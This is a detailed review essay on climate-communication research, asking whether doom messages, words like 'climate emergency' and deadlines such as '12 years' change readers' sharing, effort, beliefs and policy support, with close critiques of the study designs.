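Vlasceanu and colleagues asked every group about sharing the same practical tip, not the doom message. The tip said that giving up meat and dairy at two meals out of three could cut food-related emissions by 60%, and called this "an easy way to fight #ClimateChange". The 12.1% increase in sharing therefore shows that people who had just read something frightening were more willing to pass on practical advice. That resembles the combination of threat and remedy that efficacy theories of fear recommend. The result is often taken to mean that doom spreads, but it is poor evidence about how far frightening posts travel by themselves.

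People also only said they were willing to share, which takes no effort. *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* has people like, share and flag headlines in a simulated feed, which is closer to ordinary use. Local habits seem to matter more than any message, since the share of people willing to post the tip ranged from about 18% in Latvia to 93% in Kenya.

Most of the other ten approaches also increased sharing, though by less than alarm did. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, the approach that most increased people's intentions to share climate news was a "news comments" exercise about why an article mattered to them or to people they knew.

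The approach that strengthened belief most was itself fairly alarming. It described climate change as pushing human systems "beyond their ability to cope", gave two recent disasters from the participant's own region as examples, and asked participants to write about how they, their families and their communities would be affected. Americans, for instance, read about a record heatwave and Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. By the definitions used here, this is urgency framing, and arguably crisis framing. It differs from the doom message mainly because it describes places participants know, so the experiment doesn't simply compare alarming messages with calm ones.

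### What the doom message did to people with doubts

In this experiment, the doom message appeared to reduce support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was very low to moderate (0 to 65 on a 100-point scale). This was the clearest backfire on opinion, though it doesn't show up in the average. Yet the same message made even people who generally did not believe in climate change more willing to share the tip.

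An average can hide this kind of loss when most of the audience already agrees. Mean belief in the sample was about 86 out of 100. In a hypothetical example, a message raises support by 1 point among the 85% of readers who are convinced and lowers it by 4 points among the other 15%. The average rises by a quarter of a point, so a campaigner who looks only at the average will think the message harmless, even in a country that needs the votes of the doubtful 15%.

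The finding is less certain than the main result on sharing. Vlasceanu and colleagues measured belief only after people had read their messages, so they estimated each person's initial belief by subtracting the effect they thought the message had. They also fitted a single trend for how each message's effect changed with belief. Since most participants were near the top of the scale, the estimate for firm sceptics depends partly on how the effect varied among people who were not sceptics.

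Still, the result is plausible. Some of the policies were taxes on fuel, flights and meat, and people who doubt the problem may see a terrifying account of it as an attempt to win their support for those taxes. They can share a tip about dinner without supporting any tax.

### The tree-planting task

Vlasceanu and colleagues measured effort with a deliberately boring task. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, such as 47. For each page completed, the researchers paid for a real tree to be planted, up to eight per participant. People could stop at any time without penalty. The project planted 333,333 trees.

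None of the 11 approaches led people to plant more trees than the control group, and four, including the doom message, appeared to reduce planting. This is the result people cite when they say doom and gloom stops people from acting.

The four were also among the approaches that took the most time. The control group only read a short extract from a novel. The other groups read longer texts, answered questions or wrote letters, and the tree task came last for all of them.

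Suppose everyone is willing to spend 15 minutes on the survey, the middle part takes 7 minutes, and each page of numbers takes 1 minute. Suppose also that no text affects how much people care about trees.

| Opening text | Minutes spent on it | Minutes left for the trees | Trees planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Dickens passage | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Long, dull, neutral text | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Long doom message | 4 | 4 | 4 |

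The doom group plants three fewer trees than the Dickens group, although by assumption the message changed nobody's mind. Measuring the effect of alarm requires comparing the doom group with a group that read the long neutral text. If the doom group had planted only three trees, alarm would have reduced effort by one tree and reading time would have reduced it by three. If it had planted five, alarm would have raised effort by one tree, even though the group still planted two fewer than the Dickens group. The real experiment had no long neutral text, so its raw results don't show whether alarm reduced effort, raised it or had no effect.

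The other approaches that reduced planting support the explanation based on time. In one, people wrote a letter to a child describing what they were doing to protect the planet. In another, they saw a friendly flier inviting people to work together, then answered 15 questions. Both took a long time without being frightening. The case against alarm would be much stronger if only the alarming approaches had reduced planting.

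Vlasceanu and colleagues tried to correct for this by adjusting statistically for the time people spent on each approach. Five of the 11 approaches then appeared to increase tree planting, but the doom message was not one of them, and some of the negative effects remained. The adjustment only partly solves the problem, because people who spend longer on a text may be slow readers or unusually conscientious, and either group might plant a different number of trees whatever they had read.

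The task was also capped at eight pages. About half of the participants completed all of them, so no message could have raised their scores.

The problem with time matters even more for headlines than for long articles. Reading a 5,000-word essay on the end of civilisation takes up part of an evening in which the reader might have written to a politician. A headline takes two seconds to read, so any part of the effect that came from time spent reading would disappear.

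### Two more tests of effort

Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, measured effort in a way that removes the time problem. Their 3,055 participants, from six countries, had just read the messages in the 63-country experiment and began the new task in the same sitting.

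The new task had 24 rounds. In each, people could rest for ten seconds and earn three credits for a charity, or click a set number of boxes within ten seconds and earn up to 20. The researchers set each person's number between 50% and 95% of the most boxes that person had clicked during practice. Both options took the same time, so nobody could finish sooner by resting. In half the rounds the credits went to a charity that reduces carbon emissions, and in the other half to one that provides food to prevent starvation.

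People in the control group worked more often for food than for the climate. The doom message closed that gap, raising how often people chose to work for the climate, relative to food, by about three percentage points. With 12 climate rounds each, that is equivalent to roughly one extra decision to work for every three people. The tree task showed the opposite effect with the same text and some of the same readers.

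This doesn't prove that doom motivates people, partly because the score measures the difference between work for a climate charity and work for a food charity, so it can rise when people do less for the food charity. If the doom message had left work for the climate at 60% and reduced work for food from 64% to 61%, the score would have risen by three points.

The result could also be luck. Cutler and colleagues tested 11 approaches, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one false positive. The doom message's effect was narrowly significant on the first measure but not significant on the second, which used a mathematical model to estimate how steeply each person discounted a reward as the required effort rose. Cutler and colleagues therefore draw their main conclusions from the two approaches that succeeded on both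 measures. One was the account of local disasters that had strengthened belief the most. The other presented climate change as a threat to the participant's national way of life and environmental action as patriotic.

Another difficulty is that the researchers excluded 2,811 of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the task, either for misunderstanding the instructions or for missing more than a fifth of the rounds. These rules are sensible for getting clean data, and the team found evidence that they may explain part of the disagreement with the tree results. But if alarm had made some people stop trying, they would have missed rounds and been excluded.

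In the second test, Köbrich León, Picard and Schobin (2024) ran three studies in Germany with 10,670 people, reported in *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity*. They looked for behavioural spillovers, the effects of one good deed (or of the message that prompted it) on the next. Participants read a newspaper article about helping scientists build an app that estimates the carbon footprint of food. They could then help by sorting up to 30 photographs of meals, and later sign a real petition for a car tax that takes more account of carbon emissions.

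Some people read a neutral article. Others read the same article with an extra paragraph that either praised environmental action or, in the "doom-and-gloom" version, condemned inaction. The versions differed by only one paragraph, so differences in reading time can't have affected the results much.

In the first study, the doom-and-gloom paragraph had no detectable effect on whether people took up the task or signed the petition. The estimated change in the share taking up the task was a fall of 2.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 5.5 to a rise of 0.8. The team found a slight decline in that share only when they pooled all three studies.

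That decline is a backfire in the sense used here, since the comparison was a neutral article. But in the first study the cheerful paragraph lowered uptake by almost exactly as much, 2.3 points, which could also have been due to chance. The next two studies tested only the doom-and-gloom and neutral versions, so the pooled analysis had many more people for detecting harm from the gloomy paragraph but no more for detecting harm from the cheerful one. Both paragraphs may well have put people off a little by urging them to do something.

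The label "doom-and-gloom" is also misleading. The paragraph included phrases such as "stop being inactive" and a call to change "lifestyles that destroy the planet", and in a pilot study it made readers feel guilty and ashamed. A doom message can terrify readers without blaming them for anything, but this paragraph accused them. The slight decline is therefore better evidence of how people respond to scolding than of how they respond to warnings of catastrophe.

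Köbrich León and colleagues also varied how prominent the buttons for accepting and leaving the task were. The more favourable layout raised uptake by 37 percentage points, more than ten times the effect of any wording. Paul Lohmann reports a large online experiment in which a plain call to act on climate change did at least as well as appeals to positive or negative emotions. Making an action easy may do more to get people to take it than making the message more frightening or more hopeful.

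### Why sharing and effort can move in opposite directions

Alarm may increase quick acts but not slow ones. Sharing a post, giving to a charity and clicking boxes for ten seconds all happen while the feeling is fresh, and alarm increased all three, though the evidence for the boxes is doubtful. The eight pages of numbers in the tree task take much longer, and planting fell. The usual explanation is that alarm prompts only acts that demand little of people, but that doesn't fit the donations in Sinclair's experiments well, because donating costs money. The distinction between quick and slow acts also matches Sinclair's idea that a threat drives people to immediate action. However, it relies on the tree task, where the time people had already spent could explain the whole fall.

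Another possibility is that sharing and acting require different beliefs. People can pass on a warning without thinking that the danger is avoidable, but spending ten minutes on a tedious task to get a few trees planted makes sense only if the trees will help. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the doom message may have made such small contributions look futile, which is what Witte's model would predict for someone like Maya. However, everyone was told in the instructions that planting trees was one of the best ways to combat climate change, so the task did offer a remedy. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to ask people after each message how much good they thought a tree would do.

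A third explanation is that sharing replaces effort, because people who have posted something feel they have done enough. In the 63-country experiment, people willing to share also planted more trees, and this held within every group. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since helpful people tend to do more of both.

The German studies provide a better test because they varied the prominence of the buttons at random, which led many people to do the picture task who would otherwise have skipped it. If one good deed used up people's goodwill, these extra helpers should have been less likely to sign the petition. Doing the task lowered signing by an estimated one percentage point, with a margin of six points either way. The studies therefore showed no sign of a large trade-off, although sorting photographs is not the same as posting on social media.

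The rise in sharing and the fall in effort may also come from different people. Suppose that out of 1,000 readers, a frightening message leads 100 to share who would not have otherwise, and leads 50 others to give up early on the task. Sharing rises and effort falls across the group, but no reader changed in both ways. Group averages can't show whether the same people changed in both ways or different people changed in each. The advice to campaigners depends on which is true, because they can send the two groups different messages if the groups are separate.

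### What a single message cannot show

Participants in the climate experiments read the messages because it was part of the study. On Upworthy, only about one view in 72 led to a click. People who choose to open a frightening article may differ from those who don't, so the average effect on all participants could be a poor guide to the effect on the people who would open it.

Headline tests are also limited because they compare different headlines for the same story while the rest of the internet stays the same. An outlet that adds alarm may take readers from calmer rivals, but if they all add it, much of the advantage could disappear because readers have no more time than before. Upworthy's click rates fell during the tests. Robertson and colleagues think Upworthy's style may have worked best while it was new, but Facebook also changed its policies in response to the site, which could also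 explain the fall.

None of the experiments followed people for more than a day or so, which is too short to detect later avoidance. The tasks were also little like what climate campaigners usually ask for. People picked out numbers, clicked boxes or sorted photographs alone at a screen, and finished within minutes. Vlasceanu and colleagues call for tests of activism, advocacy and civic participation.

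Even the 63-country experiment could have missed a rise in activism. If an alarming message turned one reader in 1,000 into a committed organiser, that would be about five people in a group of nearly 5,000. Their extra effort would not show up in the average number of trees, and the study ended before they could have organised anything.

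## Do words such as "emergency" and stated deadlines change readers' minds?

The doom message in the 63-country experiment differed from its control text in subject, length, pictures and tone, so nobody can tell which of these differences produced its effects. Other researchers have swapped only a single term or added a single date. Their results are less informative about alarm in general, but more useful to an editor deciding whether to follow the Guardian and write "climate emergency".

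### "Emergency" in a news tweet

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, ran one of the first experiments on the new vocabulary. According to Bindman, 2,333 people took part. They saw short news posts made to look like Associated Press tweets, each with a headline, a picture and the opening of a story. Each person saw posts about the impacts of climate change, such as wildfires, about action, such as states' climate plans, or about both. The posts used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", which made nine combinations of story type and term.

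The choice of term made no difference to participants' reported fear, hope, belief in collective action, support for climate policies or intended political action. But "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and newsworthy than "climate change" did. Feldman and Hart suggest that the word may have struck readers as alarmist or sensational.

The loss of credibility is a backfire, though a small one. The other results are null, but fairly informative. If Feldman and Hart divided their sample evenly, about 780 people saw each term, and the margin of error on the difference between two terms is roughly 0.1 standard deviations. The average fear appeal in the meta-analyses had an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. The study would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size in either direction, but it could have missed a very small one.

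The subject of the posts mattered more than the term they used. People who read posts about impacts were more afraid, less hopeful and less confident that action would help than people who read posts about action. They also found the posts less credible. The result supports including more about solutions, but it doesn't show that news of impacts backfires, because there was no comparison group that read nothing.

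Feldman told Grist that the terms may have spread so widely that people no longer notice them. By one count, "climate crisis" was 20 times as common in 2021 as in 2018. The posts were also short, and longer exposure could have a larger effect. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* reports that Feldman and Hart, who did not measure long-term effects, thought years of exposure might build support for action or might cause some audiences to disengage.

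### How a null result became a backfire

Within weeks, Hoffman (2021) wrote in *New Report Reveals Media's Climate Alarmism Irks Readers* that the experiment had found that alarmist phrasing makes people "less engaged in environmental advocacy". The article also quotes the abstract's statement that terminology had no effect on engagement. Hoffman nevertheless concludes that news organisations should tone down their coverage if they want readers to care.

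Two findings resemble this claim. The loss of credibility could loosely count as turning people off, and people who read about impacts had less hope than people who read about action. But Hoffman attributes the difference in hope to the words "crisis" and "emergency", when it came from the subject of the stories. Feldman and Hart also asked about intended political action, not advocacy, and the terms did not change it. Hoffman adds a 2019 poll in which most Americans opposed paying more for energy to combat climate change, which has no bearing on how journalists should word their stories.

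Writers with different politics also misread the experiment. Bindman, in the left-leaning New Statesman, cites it in support of Funmibi Ogunlesi's warning that emergency framing fuels fatalism. If it did, people who saw "crisis" or "emergency" should have reported less hope and a weaker belief in collective action, and they didn't. In the Washington Examiner's *Word of the Week*, a sceptical columnist quotes the null result accurately, then suggests that the emergency frame may imply fatalism anyway. The column bases this on a remark by Feldman and Hart that treating climate change as a perpetual emergency could desensitise some people. They were guessing about long exposure, and the column leaves out their other guess, that it might build support.

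A finding of no effect is a good reason for a campaigner with a limited budget to stop spending money on word choice. It doesn't justify avoiding the stronger words, and Feldman told Grist that nobody should drop them because of this research.

### Familiar and unfamiliar terms

In a larger experiment in the United States, *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra, 2024) randomly assigned 5,137 people to one of five terms: "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". People rated how familiar the term was, how much it concerned them and how urgent it seemed, and said whether they would support climate-friendly policies and eat less red meat.

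Close to 90% of people knew "climate change" and "global warming", but only a third knew "climate justice", according to the USC Price School, where Bruine de Bruin teaches. Concern followed a similar order, at about 70% for the two familiar terms, 65% for "climate crisis" and "climate emergency", and 48% for "climate justice", according to Grist. There was no evidence that "crisis" or "emergency" made the problem seem more urgent than the familiar terms did. The choice of term had less effect on policy support and willingness to eat less meat, although "climate justice" again came last.

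The words "crisis" and "emergency" may have slightly reduced concern. With about 1,000 people per term, a five-point gap between two terms has a margin of error of about four points either way. The gap is also hard to interpret because people were rating the term they had been given. Someone who is very worried about droughts and heatwaves can still hesitate to express concern about a "climate emergency" because the phrase is new to them or they think it exaggerates. Feldman and Hart's experiment is more relevant to editors, since people read the terms in news stories and then answered questions about climate change.

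Bruine de Bruin and colleagues favour familiarity as the explanation, since it is hard to worry about something you may never have heard of. People who didn't know a term were generally less likely to express concern, urgency or support for policies. This is suggestive, but people who ignore climate news will tend to miss new terms and also care less about climate change. A better test would explain the term to everyone first and see whether the differences disappeared.

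Goldwert, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, came close to testing this. Participants read a definition of climate change that used one of ten terms, including "global heating", "carbon pollution" and, in the second of two studies, "global boiling", and then said how willing they were to take action. Young (2025), in *Calling it the ‘climate crisis’ doesn’t spur more action*, gives the samples as 6,132 people in 63 countries and 1,601 American adults. About 74% of the first group and 57% of the second were willing to act, whichever term they read. The lack of effect held across political ideologies, ages and levels of education.

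In the American study, the term also had no effect on concern. That fits the familiarity explanation, because everyone had seen the term's definition. But fewer than 200 people saw each term, so a drop of five points, like the one in the larger American experiment, could easily have gone undetected.

Some public summaries overstated the case against strong terms. USC Price School's *Just say “climate change”* said that "the gentler approach is more effective". That is true of concern, by a small margin. On urgency, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found no evidence that the stronger terms did better, which does not show that they did worse. In The Conversation's *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024), the researchers wrote that responses were similar among Republicans, Democrats and independents, but their paper reports that the effects of the terms on concern and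 urgency varied with political leaning. A person's politics predicted their answers better than the term did.

The most detailed evidence that "climate crisis" might backfire with particular groups comes from Taiwan. *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling* (Hung and Bayrak, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 1,892 people in November 2019. Interviewers asked everyone the same 13 questions, using "climate change" for about half and "climate crisis" for the rest. None of the 13 answers differed reliably between the two halves of the sample.

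Hung and Bayrak then looked for differences within groups by gender, age, education and worldview, and found some in both directions. Women who heard "climate crisis" were slightly more likely to say they planned to reduce their impact. People with hierarchical values, who broadly accept rank and authority, had slightly less faith in collective action when they heard the phrase, averaging 4.18 instead of 4.33. Grist described this research as showing that crisis framing backfired among people with a conservative outlook.

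That description is too strong. Hung and Bayrak found eight significant differences in 130 comparisons (ten groups on 13 questions), and chance would produce about six or seven at the usual 5% threshold. The largest differences were among people with individualistic values, of whom only 23 heard "climate change" and about 33 heard "climate crisis".

Some of these differences may not reflect attitudes. Men reported talking to friends and family less often about "the climate crisis" than about "climate change". The wording of a survey question can't change past conversations, but it can change which ones people count. For example, a man who complains to his friends about the hot summer may not think of that as discussing a crisis.

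Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025) objects to judging words only by whether they persuade. Its author, who once led a local newsroom, notes that journalists also had to choose between "protest", "riot" and "insurrection" for the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Nobody would call that choice unimportant because it failed to raise support for impeachment. This objection seems right, and the null results make it easier to act on, since an editor who thinks "emergency" is accurate loses very little by using it.

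According to the same article, the term "climate change" became popular partly because the Republican adviser Frank Luntz recommended it in the early 2000s as less frightening than "global warming". If terms have as little effect as these experiments suggest, the switch may have achieved less than either party believed, although Goldwert and colleagues acknowledge that terms may have mattered more in the past.

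### The argument against deadlines

A deadline is more specific than a label such as "emergency", and it can expire. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) trace the "12 years" in headlines to the climate panel's 2018 report. The report concluded that, at the current rate, warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years later. Headline writers presented the lower figure as the time left to avoid catastrophe. Chaplain instead derives the 2030 deadline from the emissions cuts needed by that year. Neither account implies that action becomes useless after 2030.

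Asayama and colleagues describe how a vague treaty goal became a deadline. In 1992, governments committed to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate. They later expressed this goal as a temperature limit, which scientists converted into a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can emit before exceeding that limit. Dividing the budget by current annual emissions gives the years remaining. If the budget were 400 billion tonnes and the world emitted 40 billion a year, ten years would remain. If emissions halved tomorrow, 20 years would remain. The deadline therefore changes with emissions, but a headline that gives a fixed year doesn't show this.

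Some critics of the climate deadline accept that time is easier to grasp than gigatonnes and that the deadline may have helped create the youth climate movement. Their first complaint is that a countdown wrongly suggests a cliff edge, when most of the damage from climate change will probably be intermittent, slow and gradual. Warming of 1.6°C is worse than 1.5°C and better than 1.7°C. The climate scientist Daniel Swain makes a similar point in UCLA's *Daniel Swain in InsideClimate News*, saying that no scientist claims there is a "magical threshold" for a habitable climate. He still finds the 2030 target useful because it shows how much depends on the next decade.

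People who believe that passing a climate threshold means catastrophe have a reason to give up once they think the world has passed it. Mike Hulme, who wrote the paper with Asayama, told Grist that passing 1.5°C could make people feel that it was "game over" and then become cynical and disillusioned.

Asayama and colleagues expect people to conclude that scientists cried wolf if a deadline passes without an obvious disaster. Some deadlines have already passed. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy published "Three years to safeguard our climate" in Nature, arguing that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions failed to fall after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) revisited the essay when the three years were up. Its writers could still defend their conditional claim about the Paris target in 2020 or later, but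 a reader who remembered only the essay's title would think that time had run out.

Asayama and colleagues also worry that politicians may respond to a tight deadline by moving it. A government could redefine success to let temperatures exceed 1.5°C for a while before coming down. It could also support solar geoengineering, which would hold down temperatures by reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth. Because this wouldn't cut emissions, the world would need to remove huge amounts of carbon later or keep reflecting sunlight indefinitely. Experiments on newspaper readers can't settle whether deadlines encourage either response.

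Asayama and colleagues also predict that deadlines will appeal mainly to people who are already worried and will alienate others. They offer no experiment to support either prediction. Their claims about fatalism and alienation need experimental evidence, though their complaint about accuracy does not.

### An experiment with "12 years"

Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse tested the fatalism claim directly in 2021. According to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, they randomly divided more than 1,000 members of an online panel into three groups. The first read a news article saying that the world had 12 years to avoid abrupt, catastrophic climate change. The second read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and the third read nothing.

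The first group felt more able than the third to do something about climate change, both as individuals and together with others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if deadlines caused despair. They also saw climate change as more severe and were more supportive of making it a government priority. Kohl and Stenhouse found no sign of disengagement.

The article that refuted the deadline also strengthened readers' belief that they could help. Kohl suggests this is because it told them that action makes a difference at any time. But only the article with the deadline raised support for political action above the level in the group that read nothing.

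The result is consistent with Witte's model, which predicts that people turn away when a threat seems greater than their ability to reduce it. A deadline can convey that time is short but also that some remains. "Twelve years left" implies that action in year three would still help. Some people may have taken the deadline as evidence that a solution exists, which the headline "Humanity Faces Doom" gives them no reason to think.

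The comparison with people who read nothing can't isolate the effect of the deadline, because any serious article about climate change might have raised support. The refutation partly addresses this problem, since it covered the same subject and did not significantly raise support. But a significant result for one article and not the other is weaker evidence than a direct difference between the two. If the deadline article had raised support by 0.20 standard deviations and the refutation by 0.12, then with about 330 people in each group only the first increase would have been statistically significant, even though the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

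Kohl and Stenhouse also asked their questions years before the deadline, so their experiment can't show what happens to the same people's trust in 2031.

### "By 2040" or "within 20 years"

Journalists can express a deadline as a date ("water shortage by 2040") or as the time left ("water shortage within 20 years"). Tetik and Faro (2025) compared the two in *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats*. They first examined 24 years of online news articles about climate change and found that 93% of those giving a time used a date.

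Earlier research had suggested that giving a date was more urgent than giving the time left, because people waiting to receive money feel that "in five months" is further off than "in October". Tetik and Faro suspected that the opposite would hold for something unpleasant. They asked 201 people to imagine either receiving or paying $3,500 and to say which wording made the wait feel shorter. The date was chosen by 58% of those who imagined receiving the money, and the time left by 62% of those who imagined paying it. Their other experiments concerned environmental threats.

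| Subject | People | Wordings compared | Result with time left | Result with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon rainforest becoming savannah | About 400 | "In 41 years" or "by 2064" | Wait felt shorter (2.17 out of 7) | 2.46 out of 7 |
| Headline on drought, with both versions shown | 150 | "In 7 years" or "by 2030" | 53% found it more urgent | 24% found it more urgent |
| Andean bears facing extinction | About 400 | "Within 40 years" or "by 2063" | Wait felt shorter (2.11 out of 7) | 2.60 out of 7 |
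| Phone notification about drought | 23,035 | "In 7 years" or "by 2030" | 2.5% clicked | 1.9% clicked |
| Choice between a bear charity and a turtle charity | 295 | Years left or year of extinction, for the bears | 54% chose the bears | 41% chose the bears |

Another 400 or so people read that the bears would still have a healthy population at the end of the same period. The wording made no reliable difference for them, so the effect seems to depend on there being a threat. King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) reports the researchers' explanation that stating the time left makes people feel a clock is counting down.

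The notification test is the most realistic because users of a news app received the message in ordinary life and could ignore it, as most did. Wording that stated the time left brought in about six more readers for every 1,000 notifications. That is a small number of people but a large proportional gain, which London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* puts at 25%.

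The charity experiment showed that time-left wording can redirect donations, but it could not show whether the wording increases them. Tetik and Faro promised to give $100 to the charity chosen by one participant, picked at random, so the choice had real consequences. When the bears seemed closer to extinction, some people chose them over the turtles. But participants could not decline to give and were not spending their own money. Faro still concludes in a summary that the wording is likely to lead to more donations. If every charity adopted it, the bears might lose their advantage and total giving might stay the same.

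Two studies count against the general claim that urgency backfires. Kohl and Stenhouse found that people who read an article with an alarming deadline scored higher on perceived threat, efficacy and policy support than people who read no article. Tetik and Faro found that the wording that felt more urgent drew more clicks and more support for a charity. Their evidence is weaker because every version that mentioned a threat also gave a time, so both wordings could have done worse than a headline with no date. The gap between the two wordings gives no reason to expect that, however.

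Tetik and Faro's dates also mark when harm will arrive, whereas the 12-year deadline limited how long people had to act. Readers told to expect "drought in seven years" don't learn whether anyone can prevent it. Wording that gives the time left also goes out of date. The phrase "drought in 7 years" in a 2023 article will mislead anyone who reads it in 2028, which may be one reason journalists prefer dates. Writing "by 2030, seven years from now" would avoid the problem, but Tetik and Faro did not test whether it keeps the urgency.

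## When do readers reject a warning instead of heeding it?

A notification saying drought will come "in 7 years" may get more people to open an article, but some of them will decide the warning is wrong, exaggerated or bossy. Suppose a newspaper runs the headline "Grave water crisis: every household must cut back now". Dan resents the order and leaves the sprinkler on. Priya can't accept that so many blameless families could lose their water, so she concludes the shortage isn't real. Lena thinks the paper is frightening people to sell subscriptions.

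Dan might accept the warning if "could" replaced "must". Priya would need to hear that the town can prevent the shortage, and Lena would need a reason to trust the newspaper. Psychologists explain the three reactions differently, and their explanations predict different things about which readers are likely to reject a warning.

| Explanation | What provokes rejection | Who should resist most | What adding a remedy should do |
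|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance (Dan) | Pressure to think or act in a certain way | People who prize their independence or already disagree | Make things worse if the remedy sounds like an order |
| Belief in a just world (Priya) | Disaster falling on innocent people | People who firmly believe that life is fair | Reduce resistance |
| Perceived manipulation (Lena) | Signs that the writer is exaggerating or playing on emotions | Anyone who notices, including people who agree about the danger | Little, unless it makes the writer seem more honest |

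The usual advice to pair every threat with a solution therefore suits Priya, but it could annoy Dan further if the solution is a new tax.

### Reactance

Reactance is the resistance people feel when a message seems to pressure them or limit their freedom. *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, a study of a very different kind of persuasion, describes it as an unpleasant, hostile state that people try to relieve by reasserting their freedom. They may argue with the message, disparage its source or do what it told them not to do, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. They resist most when the message attacks an attitude they are strongly committed to.

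Many researchers expect conservatives to show more reactance than liberals. *When Visual Communication Backfires* explains that personal autonomy is a central theme of conservatism, so conservatives may find any persuasive message more constraining. In one earlier study it cites, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change increased reactance, but only among Republicans and independents who believed that climate change wasn't happening. This suggests that doubt about climate change matters at least as much as party.

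*How to talk about climate change* (Chan, 2022) describes an experiment in which Chan and Jack Lin tested whether stressing the seriousness of climate change makes readers reject the warning. They had 762 Americans read a passage about its effects, and for half of them they added words such as "serious" and "grave". All the participants then said how likely they were to take steps such as eating local food, taking public transport and using less water. The added words lowered these intentions, especially among Republicans, some of whom said they would use even more water.

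This is a backfire because the comparison was a plainer account of the same harms. Chan still recommends telling people about the harm that inaction will do, and thinks this works better than describing the benefits of acting. On this account, the backfire comes from adjectives that tell readers how they should feel about the harm.

Chan and Lin attribute the result to reactance, on which Republicans scored higher. But they randomly assigned only the adjectives, not reactance, so other differences between Republicans and Democrats, such as their trust in climate scientists, could produce the same pattern. The answers about water are also ambiguous, because people may say they will use more water just to object to being lectured, and nobody measured how much they actually used.

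The result is also hard to reconcile with Feldman and Hart's. They tested "crisis" and "emergency", which are stronger words than "serious", on three times as many people and found no effect on intended political action. Adjectives throughout a passage may put more pressure on readers than one noun in a tweet, or people may mind pressure more when it concerns their own showers than politics. Chance could also explain the discrepancy. If 40% of Chan and Lin's participants were Republicans, about 150 of them would have read each version, and the margin of error on the difference would be more than 0.2 standard deviations.

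Chan cites similar research in which Republicans who read that 97% of leading scientists accept human-caused climate change became less likely to act. But Rode (2022) pooled 20 experiments on such consensus messages, with 19,200 participants, and found little evidence that they backfire, even though conservatives may feel some resistance. The messages improved climate attitudes slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, and the effect did not differ significantly by political affiliation.

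A later experiment added urgency to the same kind of message. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* involved 10,527 people. Some read that scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and others read that scientists also agree that it is a crisis. The plainer message did a lot to correct misperceptions of what scientists think (0.47 standard deviations) and slightly increased belief in climate change, but did not directly raise support for public action. The message that also mentioned a crisis was equally effective.

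Both messages worked better on people with right-leaning views and on people with less trust in climate scientists, probably because these groups had more misperceptions to correct. A simple version of reactance theory predicts the opposite. But this is a mild test of the theory, since a sentence about what scientists think contains no demand to give anything up.

People can also feel reactance without changing their minds. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception of scientific consensus and support for vaccination* found that consensus messages about vaccines increased reactance, and that people with right-wing views or low trust in scientists reported more of it. But it found no evidence that this reactance was related to changes in their attitudes to vaccines or their intentions. A study that measures only reactance could therefore report a backfire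 even when readers' opinions haven't changed.

There is better evidence that warnings reduce support for policies, which do restrict people. *The limits of alarm* cites a 2016 study by Scharks in which fear appeals provoked reactance among right-leaning Americans and lowered public support for climate policies. The doom message that Vlasceanu and colleagues tested in 63 countries also appeared to reduce policy support among less convinced people, though they did not establish that reactance was the cause.

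Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance* reports a study by Bilfinger in which appeals to individuals made both scientists and activists seem less expert, less honest and less well-meaning. Readers were reacting to the demand on them as individuals, which a message can make without being alarming. The German "doom-and-gloom" paragraph made a similar demand when it told readers to "stop being inactive", and a calm leaflet about diet could do the same.

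### Belief in a just world

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed a different motive in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They argued that people deeply believe the world is just, orderly and stable. Warnings about climate change threaten that belief, since the victims will include children who did nothing to cause climate change. People can protect the belief by denying or discounting the warming, and those who do become less willing to act.

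In their first experiment, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley each read one of two versions of an article about the dangers of global warming. One version ended in catastrophe and the other with possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the catastrophic ending increased scepticism about climate change and the ending with solutions reduced it. Students with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern.

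In their second experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to change how strongly people believed that the world is just. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that they gave 45 online participants in 15 American cities what looked like a word puzzle. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest unscrambled sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Everyone also watched two videos about climate change. Scepticism was 29% higher among those who had unscrambled the reassuring sentences.

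The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* presented this work as evidence of a backfire, and people still cite it that way. Neither experiment included a neutral message. The students' scepticism rose after they read the catastrophic ending, which suggests harm, but comparing them with students who had read something neutral would have given stronger evidence. In the second experiment, both groups saw the same videos, so the difference between them shows an effect of the sentences. It doesn't show whether the videos themselves increased scepticism.

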